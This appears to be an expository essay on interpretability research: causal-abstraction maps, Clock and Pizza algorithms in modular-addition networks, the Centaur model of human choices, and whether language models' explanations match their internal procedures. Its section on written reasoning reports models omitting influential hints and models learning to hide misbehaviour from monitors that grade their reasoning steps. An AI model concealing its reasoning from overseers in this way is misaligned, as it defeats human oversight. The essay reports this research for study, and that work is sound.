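But the flexible maps did not always succeed. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in one step. All their maps scored around 50%, probably because the flexible ones weren't powerful enough to find an alignment that should exist.

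### Why linear maps are different

The maps in distributed alignment search are linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A rotation doesn't change distances, so a swap can't move a network's hidden state further than the distance between the base and source states. In the three-neuron network, the states for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are only 0.1 apart. With any rotation, swapping part of one state into the other can raise the sum of the first two neurons by at most 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. That isn't enough to change the output from 0 to 1, so no rotation can make this network match the first method on every swap.

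However, a rotation doesn't always identify a single algorithm. If the third neuron held 1 instead of 0.1, we could swap the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction (0.30, 0.60, 0.67). Swapping that part from (1, 1) into (0, 0) would produce a hidden state of about (0.22, 0.45, 0.50). Its first two values add up to 0.67, so the network would output 1. The other 15 swaps would also match the first method. So with linear maps, not every network implements every algorithm, but one network can still match two.

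A restriction on the maps also needs a better justification than that it avoids an unwelcome theorem. The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store information along directions in activation space. This is plausible because each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can easily read information stored along a direction. If a map needs ten layers of its own to extract a value, we have less reason to think that the network's next layer uses that value.

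Evidence is mixed on whether neural networks represent variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list work that found linear representations in language models for tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall and grammar. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols encoded each symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction. Language models also seem to represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence against linearity, but Geiger, Harding and Icard treat such cases as multidimensional linear features, because a rotation can still pick out the plane that contains the circle. They know of no large pretrained language model in which a variable that affects the output has a non-linear representation.

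In Sutter and colleagues' tests on the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps became more accurate during training, roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that linear maps depend more on what the model has learned. But they were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear hypothesis but can't justify it formally. Considering only linear maps also risks circularity, because they can't show that a variable is stored in some other way.

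### Choosing between explanations

We can choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, but this doesn't always give an answer. In the XOR example, the second method is clearly simpler, because its values could be read directly from two neurons, while the table for the first method needed a separate entry for each combination of values. But simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different algorithm just because it needs one extra neuron. It is also unclear how much accuracy we should give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations, and never settled it.

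Simplicity can even conflict with accuracy. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects match, except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception would agree with the network on every pair, unlike the simpler algorithm without it. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the simpler algorithm might still explain more, because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented this pair.

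Another reply is that we don't need a unique explanation if the ones we have are useful. For example, an engineer who wants to change a model's output may not care whether the change works through the pathway the model normally uses. In a dispute about distributed alignment search, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can change a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway, which gives a misleading picture of how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in part that the resulting explanation could still be used to predict and control the model. That may be enough for the engineer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether two networks share a procedure. If two explanations of one network are equally useful but involve different algorithms, we can't tell from their usefulness which algorithm it shares with the other network.

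Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion about implementation. They hold that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the interventions match, however complicated the map. We could, at least in principle, use such a map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation. People who ask how a system works usually want to predict what it will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training, and most maps are no use for that.

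Their example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the pairs are both matching or both different. If she does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the two results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. The explanation predicts this only if the arrows affect the same internal state that the faces did. A map that matched each picture she had seen to a suitable brain state would not predict how she would do with arrows.

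Sutter and colleagues found this kind of failure in their own maps. When they trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The maps had worked on new sentences in their main experiments, so the result depended on the choice of test inputs. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. In one task, a model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

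This is a better reason for limiting maps than simplicity or linearity, because we can test it without assuming how the network stores information. It may eventually support using non-linear maps for some networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect researchers will need to handle more complicated arrangements of information, and cite two papers from 2026 on arrangements that models form naturally. They also think the right limit may differ between brains and artificial networks.

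Generalisation is a demanding but incomplete test for comparing two networks. If any map is allowed, a network that had memorised every answer could count as implementing the same algorithm as one that worked the answers out, provided both met Sutter and colleagues' assumptions. For the comparison to be informative, a researcher has to decide which kinds of map to allow before searching, find the algorithm in both networks, and then check it on inputs not used in the search. She also has to test rival algorithms the same way, because finding a rotation that reveals one method of computing XOR doesn't rule out another rotation that reveals a different method.

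## Modular addition: whether trained networks run one algorithm or two

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally often train small networks on this task, usually with a prime modulus such as 59.

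Modular addition is a clean test of whether systems that behave alike also share an internal mechanism. With a modulus of 59 there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can check them all, which nobody can do with a language model. If two networks answer every question correctly, they give the same answers, and any remaining difference between them must lie in how they reach those answers.

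*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that networks trained on modular addition learn at least two different algorithms. In two later papers, a largely overlapping team argues that the networks have much more in common.

### The Clock

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. A network represents each number by a list of values called an embedding, and Zhong and colleagues found circles when they plotted the embeddings along the directions of greatest variation. The number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 360° × k/p, p is the modulus, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. For an ordinary clock, p is 12, k is 1 and w is 30°.

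The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, using the formulas

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is at the resulting angle:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 3 + 5, the angles are 90° and 150°, which add up to 240°, the position of 8. The score is 1 for 8, 0.87 for 7 and 9, and −1 for 2, which is opposite 8 on the circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method, which rotates points around a circle, with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. Neel Nanda and colleagues had reported the rotation method in a trained transformer before Zhong's group began its work.

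The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, which combines information from different positions in the input, because the attention weights depend on the input.

### The Pizza

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For example, 3 + 5 and 9 + 11 both equal 8 modulo 12. The point halfway between 3 and 5 is in the direction of 4, and the point halfway between 9 and 11 is in the direction of 10. Since 4 and 10 are opposite each other, both points lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the area closest to that line forms two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of pizza. The network only has to identify which pair of slices contains the halfway point.

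It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the halfway point is (x, y), a simple version of the algorithm calculates

α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2,

and gives each answer c the score α cos(wc) + β sin(wc). For 3 + 5, the halfway point is (−0.43, 0.75), so α is −0.32 and β is −0.61. The score is 0.69 for 8, 0.61 for 9 and 0.58 for 7. Absolute values are easy for these networks to compute because their neurons use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

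Trained networks use a more complicated combination. In one network that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 values after the ReLU step served a single circle. The result is close to

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock score multiplied by the halfway point's distance from the centre. For 3 + 5, that distance is cos 30°, or 0.87. For 1 + 7, it is zero, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other.

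| Answer | 3 + 5, Clock | 3 + 5, Pizza | 1 + 7, Clock | 1 + 7, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 or 9 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.87 | −1 | 0 |

The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, as it is for 2 and 8 and for 3 and 9. The three sums have different answers, so the Pizza algorithm can't compute 1 + 7 from this circle alone.

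With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. The main circles in the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied had k = 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the scores are multiplied by 0.03 on the first circle, 0.93 on the second and 0.13 on the third. If the circles count equally, the correct answer's total is 1.09, which is still higher than any other answer's. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every question wrong when the two numbers differed by certain amounts.

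### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever their values and so can't multiply them together. They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart.

Gradient symmetry measures whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects a score in the same way as the same change to the second number's. It does in the Pizza, because the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number's embedding depends on the other number. We can calculate from the Clock's formulas that the similarity between the two effects is cos(w(a − b)), which is 0.5 for 3 + 5.

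Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are the same distance apart, as a fraction of how much it varies overall. It is near 0 if the distance between the numbers determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm, and near 1 if the distance makes little difference.

| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
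| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The evidence for the Pizza is strong. On each of the main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The evidence for the Clock is less direct. The second network's average gradient symmetry was 33%, which shows that it wasn't a pure Pizza. But this also suggests that it wasn't a pure Clock, because a network that followed the Clock's formulas exactly would have an average of zero, as cos(w(a − b)) averages zero over all pairs.

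Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, the switch happened at attention closer to ordinary, and one very wide network with fully ordinary attention still learned the Pizza. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

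Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues deferred study of the algorithms those networks use. The results suggest that trained networks use more than two algorithms.

### The Chinese remainder account

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these circular solutions are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one calculation with several smaller ones.

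For example, we can add 9 and 11 on a 12-hour clock using the remainders from dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing 9 and 11 by 3 leaves remainders of 0 and 2, which add up to 2. Dividing them by 4 leaves 1 and 3, which add up to 4, and this wraps round to 0. The answer is 8, the only number from 1 to 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar. On the circle with k = 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than 2 × 59. A neuron that most strongly supports the answer 8 therefore also strongly supports 1 and 15. On the circle with k = 3, the neighbours of 8 are 28 and 47. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, and 8 is the only strong candidate on both circles.

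They also prove that a network doesn't need many circles. If it picks m values of k at random and counts the circles equally, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five circles are enough for a modulus of 59, and nine are enough for 5,900. In their experiments, the number of circles grew at roughly this logarithmic rate in Clock-type transformers, Pizza-type transformers and simpler networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which isn't prime, the networks preferred values of k that share a factor with 66 and therefore give exact remainders. This supports the comparison with the theorem.

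However, McCracken and colleagues' account is compatible with the claim that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They use "algorithm" to mean the whole network's strategy, whereas Zhong and colleagues use it to mean what happens on a single circle. A pure Clock and a pure Pizza could each use several circles to narrow down the answer. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different circuits could carry out their algorithm, much as two programs can search a road network in the same order but store their lists of places differently.

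### The disc and the torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing even on a single circle.

They start from the earlier finding that most neurons in the first layer after attention receive an input close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. They then prove that a group of these neurons with the same k can represent pairs of numbers in one of two ways.

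If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group's values depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's halfway point, and the points for all pairs form a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group keeps all four coordinates of the two numbers. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where one number gives the position around the ring and the other gives the position around the tube. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) share a point on the disc but not on the torus.

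The Clock would instead put every pair on a circle, at the angle for a + b. Neurons of this type can't do that, because each one adds a function of a alone to a function of b alone, and cos(w(a + b)) can't be written as such a sum.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a group of neurons from each of two networks that Zhong's group had released, a Clock network and a Pizza network. In both, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. The Clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a torus in a different kind of network, which has no attention and receives the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them.

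Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most. On a measure where 0 means that two distributions are identical, the distributions for transformers with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from the distribution for networks with a torus. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

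This is good evidence that Zhong and colleagues overstated the difference between their two networks, but some differences remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention respond partly to a + b itself, as in the Clock. Using the same kind of measure, they found that the two types of transformer were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetry. They call this distance small in their text but label it a "very strong difference" in their table.

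One of Zhong and colleagues' results is also hard to reconcile with a pure disc. When they restricted the Clock network to a single circle, its accuracy didn't depend on how far apart the two numbers were. A network that relied only on a disc should have failed on nearly opposite pairs, as the Pizza network did. The result can't be explained by circles making up for one another's weak spots, which Zhong and colleagues found they can do, because only one circle was used. The few neurons that respond to a + b might explain it, or information might reach the output without passing through the neurons they examined.

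Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Other researchers still use their terms. For example, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) compares the embedding weights in one of its constructions to the Pizza.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of this dispute is factual. The released Clock network either multiplies the coordinates to find the angle for a + b, or mostly adds the embeddings and works from the halfway point. An experimenter could test this by running the network on 3 + 5 but replacing one circle's values just after attention with those from 4 + 4. In a pure Clock nothing would change, since both sums are at 240°, but in a Pizza the score for 8 would rise from 0.87 to 1. The test would add to the evidence from the shape of the representation, because a direction that accounts for less than 1% of the variation can still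 affect the output.

The rest of the dispute is about classification, and more experiments can't settle it. Since there is no general definition of "the same algorithm", researchers have to choose which differences count.

| What makes two networks the same | Pure Clock and Pizza | Disc and torus |
|---|---|---|
| Their scores depend on distance in the same way | different | different |
| One representation is a linear projection of the other | different | same |
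| They combine several circles to narrow down the answer | same | same |

Zhong and colleagues come closest to the first standard, defining the Pizza by the pattern of its scores and not by the exact circuit that produces them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the second when they place the disc and the torus in the same class. Adding the two numbers' coordinates together, which is a linear operation, turns a torus into a disc. McCracken and colleagues use the third standard.

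Even if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about both transformers, networks trained on modular addition can still give the same answers in different ways. Among networks without attention, those that add the embeddings and those that keep them side by side are at nearly opposite ends of both of Zhong's measures. Whether they run two algorithms or two versions of one depends on the standard for counting algorithms as the same.

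### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

All these researchers had to describe an algorithm before they could say whether two networks shared it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that skips this step. It is based on the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

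To compare two networks, a researcher first makes variants of each by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, so the variants should still run the original network's algorithm. She then records the internal activations of all the networks on the same inputs. The distance between two networks depends on how accurately a linear formula can turn each one's activations into the other's.

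Next, she checks whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, its own variant should be closer only about half the time. If they don't, it should be closer almost every time. Sun and Toneva turn the results into a score called congruity. If a network's own variant is closer in a share q of all the comparisons, then

congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|.

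The score is 1 when q is 0.5, 0.1 when q is 0.95, and 0 when q is 1. However, the score can be high even when the two sets of networks are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are all very similar to it, while the second network's variants differ from the second network more than the first network does. The first network is then always closer to its own variant than to the second network's, but the second network is never closer to its own, so q is 0.5 and the score is 1.

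Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task where they knew the algorithms. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this. Four sort the list first, and one of these, for example, then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two check for repeated numbers without sorting.

They converted each method into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it that differed in size and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method and low between those that used different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between the sorting and non-sorting methods. The test therefore seems to detect partial similarity, such as a shared first step, as well as complete agreement.

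Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to predict who receives a gift, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models they examined used one circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes used another.

For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of attention components outside the known circuit. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family have similar designs and training, which could by themselves make their activations similar. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain.

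To use the test, a researcher must know which parts of the network are irrelevant to the algorithm, though she doesn't need to know the algorithm itself. Her choice of changes also sets the level of detail at which the test compares algorithms. If she allowed only very small changes, two versions of the same general strategy could count as different.

Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two networks' activations sets limits on how different their algorithms can be. The proofs assume that the networks' outputs are similar, that small changes to a circuit cause only proportionally small changes in the activations, and that the activations contain the information needed to compare the circuits. They also assume that a linear formula is a good way to compare activations, though Sun and Toneva say that other measures of similarity are possible. Even under these assumptions, similar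 activations are strong evidence of similar algorithms only if implementations of each algorithm don't vary too much.

Sun and Toneva didn't include modular addition in their experiments, but their test would tend to separate the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put in one class, because it measures the error in both directions. A linear formula can turn a torus into a disc but not the reverse, because the disc no longer records the two numbers separately.

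## What language models' answers and explanations show about their procedures

Researchers cannot check a whole language model as completely as they can check a modular-addition network. Claims about how language models reach their answers therefore usually rest on narrower evidence: whether a model's choices match people's, how it explains its answers, and what researchers find when they measure parts of the network.

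### Centaur's match with human choices

Centaur is an unusually broad attempt to make a model choose as people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten as text. The texts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each text describes a task and then lists what one person saw and chose. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

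The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured the probability p that Centaur gave to each choice these people made. Their score is the average of −ln p, so a lower score is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. The table gives their main results as typical probabilities for Centaur, Llama and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

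| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choosing among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

In the second test, people chose between magic carpets that led to different places. The training data had included the same task with spaceships. The third test had three options, while similar tasks in the training data had two or more than three. The last test involved logical reasoning, and Binz and colleagues had left every study of it out of the training data.

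Centaur did best in every row, and it beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The last row is harder to interpret because its questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept all five, giving each a 20% chance would have predicted people's answers slightly better than Centaur did.

Musslick (2025) points out that a model can predict a participant's next response from earlier ones and still behave implausibly when it acts alone. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur for this in three tasks by feeding its own choices back to it. In a task with two options, Centaur averaged 54.1 and people averaged 52.8. In a task with spaceships, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, while others work out which ship leads where. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of them.

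Centaur's activations also predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, and its uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. But a separate statistical model predicted the response times from that uncertainty, so this doesn't mean that Centaur itself spends longer on hard choices.

### Changing the task

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on the description of the task. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and either deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer J every time, or deleted everything except the person's string of choices.

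Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the misleading order, and on two of the four when it had only the string of choices. Its predictions were significantly worse than with the original text in every case, so it makes some use of the description.

The first two changes are weaker tests than they look. In one record, for example, a person refuses to plant a tree, gets nothing, and would have gained 50 points by planting it, so a reader could work out the task. And if someone often doesn't press J, a good predictor should conclude that she isn't following the order to press it. The third result is stronger evidence, because a string of letters contains nothing about trees or points. On those two tasks, Centaur could beat the specialised models without knowing what the task was.

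A model can use people's habits to predict their choices. If someone repeats her previous choice 80% of the time, a predictor that used only this fact would give her choices a typical probability of 61%, compared with the specialised models' average of 57%. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this in the order of people's choices. When they removed the earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

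Other critics looked for situations where Centaur and people behave differently. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report wildly implausible behaviour after simple changes to an experiment. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur predicted people well on digit-memory tests of a certain length, but it could also recall lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, while most people manage about seven. It also either kept a whole list or lost it, which people don't do. Centaur and people differed only on the longer lists, much as the two banks disagreed only once they accepted guarantors.

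Small changes of wording can also distinguish a model's judgements from people's. Richardson and colleagues cite work on moral judgement in which Schröder and colleagues (2026) reworded a task in ways that changed its meaning for people but not for the model. For example, changing one letter turns "shame" into "shave" in a description of cutting off a man's beard to shame him.

Richardson and colleagues also cite Rmus and colleagues (2026), two of whom had helped build Centaur. Rmus's team gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and to agents built from the most capable current models. Measures of how each did a task could distinguish people from agents even when they performed equally well. On these measures, Centaur was more like people than the agents were, but it was still distinguishable from people. Training a model directly on the measures made it more like people on the training tasks,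 but improved it little on new ones.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) looked for other models that match people as well as Centaur does. Some language models that were given a description of the spaceship task, but not trained on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Models without this training could also match brain activity closely. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good match is weak evidence of a human-like mechanism. Their result fits that conclusion, though all of these systems are language models and may work in similar ways.

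### Whether Centaur proposes a mechanism

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur proposes no mechanism of cognition. They compare it with ACT-R and Soar, two computer models of the mind that specify how memory and learning work. Both rule out some behaviour, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn to predict people who did this if someone trained it on their choices. Its success therefore gives little reason to prefer one account of human memory to another.

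Orr and colleagues add that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. That ratio exaggerates how freely the model could fit the data, because Binz and colleagues trained only the parameters they added, about ten per choice, and tested the model on people and tasks outside its training data. But the main objection doesn't depend on overfitting, because a model could predict new people's choices perfectly without describing the steps they take to make them.

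The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions about a newer critical study when *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* was published. Their original paper answers part of the objection, since it treats turning the model into a theory as unfinished work. It suggests examining Centaur's activations for hypotheses about how people process information. Centaur has a mechanism in the sense that some series of steps produces its predictions, but nobody has yet described those steps.

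Binz and colleagues also give an example of how such a model could help psychologists find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated as good or bad. Some experts were more reliable than others, so people could use tallying, take-the-best or a weighted sum. Binz and colleagues prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

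Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted but the rule had not. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of tallying and take-the-best, the score fell to 71.7. They conclude that people combine heuristics rather than use a weighted sum.

The evidence doesn't clearly support that distinction. Tallying gives each of the four experts a weight of 1, and Binz and colleagues represent take-the-best with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If their final model averages the two heuristics' scores equally, it is a single weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Centaur helped them find weights that fit better, but someone using that one set of weights would make the same choices as someone combining the two rules.

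### A language model's account of its own arithmetic

Researchers can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) and compared the model's explanation with what they found inside the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when given the sum 36 + 59. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

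Lindsey and colleagues found two other processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, and in effect looked up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combined the two results to get 95.

This works as long as the estimate is close enough. If 92 is within 4 of the true sum, the sum must lie between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. If the estimate could be wrong by 5, the range would include both 87 and 97, so a last digit of 7 would no longer identify the answer.

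The two methods should also lead to different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is ten too low, but this can happen only in sums with a carry. A bad estimate can also put the answer out by ten, even in a sum without a carry, such as 31 + 42. If a model often made errors of ten in sums without a carry, that would be evidence against its explanation, even if nobody could see inside the model.

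Lindsey and colleagues inferred these processes from a more interpretable network that they trained to imitate parts of the original. They traced the processes in that network, then checked some of them by intervening on the original. They say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition case is among the clearer ones.

The model's explanation may be wrong without being a lie. The model could have learned to explain addition from text written by people who carry the 1, and separately learned to get sums right. Nothing in that training would make the explanation match the method. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people also gave confident but mistaken reasons for what they had done.

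### Written reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude answered 36 + 59 before explaining how it got the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and everything they write becomes input for what they write next. The text can therefore be part of the procedure, like the working someone writes down when adding a long column of numbers. But a model can also write steps that have little to do with how it gets its answer.

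In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. A model that switched to the hinted answer should have mentioned the hint in its reasoning, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

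This test can show that an account leaves something out, but not that the account is correct. An account could mention the hint and still describe the rest of the model's calculation wrongly.

Training can change these rates a great deal. In "Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2025), Miles Turpin and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge cues that influenced its answers. The rate rose from 8% to 43%, and then to 94% after further training with rewards. But Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that grading a model's written steps can teach it to leave misbehaviour out of those steps while continuing to misbehave.

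Richardson and colleagues cite Jia and Mu (2026) for the finding that whether a model relies on its written reasoning to reach its answer depends mostly on the difficulty of the task and the model's training. A model that can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps has more trouble hiding those steps from a monitor that reads them. But even then, the text can leave out things that influenced the answer, as Richardson and colleagues report from Bürger and colleagues (2026).

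An experimenter can test whether a model uses a written step by changing that step, much as an interchange intervention changes a value inside a network. Suppose a model works out 37 × 24 by the school method, writing 148 and 740 before it answers 888. The experimenter changes the 148 to 158 and lets the model continue. If the model uses the written steps, it should now answer 898. If it still answers 888, it may have corrected the error, or it may have worked out the answer without using the written steps.

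Even an answer of 898 would leave the smaller steps unknown. The model gets from "4 × 37" to "148" without writing anything in between, and it might do this by carrying, by looking up the answer, or by combining an estimate with a last digit. Written reasoning can therefore be faithful at one level of detail without giving any information about the level below.

### Two definitions of an induction head

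Measuring a network's internal parts can leave the same question open, because researchers can define a part by what it does or by how it does it. A well-known example is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that copy information from earlier text. If a text has mentioned "Anna Petrov" and "Anna" appears again, an induction head retrieves "Petrov" from the earlier mention and makes it more likely as the next word.

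Nelson Elhage and colleagues described two ways an induction head can work in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021). In the first, an earlier head marks each word with the word before it, so in "Anna Petrov" it marks "Petrov" with "Anna". When "Anna" comes up again, the induction head finds the word with that mark, "Petrov", and copies it. In the second, the earlier head finds the previous "Anna" and passes on its position. Both need two heads in different layers to work together.

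"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Catherine Olsson and colleagues, 2022) uses a behavioural definition of induction heads, which is easier to apply to large models. A researcher gives the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeats the sequence. Each head gets one score for how strongly it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy, and another for how much it raises the probability of the token it attends to. A head is classed as an induction head if both scores are high, whatever mechanism it uses.

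The definitions don't always pick out the same heads. If the random sequence is 50 tokens long, the right token to attend to is always 49 places back, so a head that always copied the token at that distance would score perfectly without comparing any tokens. Conversely, a head that used the marks from an earlier head but copied only surnames would have the right mechanism but score badly on random tokens.

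A researcher could use sequences of different lengths to expose the head that simply counts 49 places back. She could also disable the earlier head that marks the words, which would stop a head that relies on the marks but wouldn't affect one that counts.

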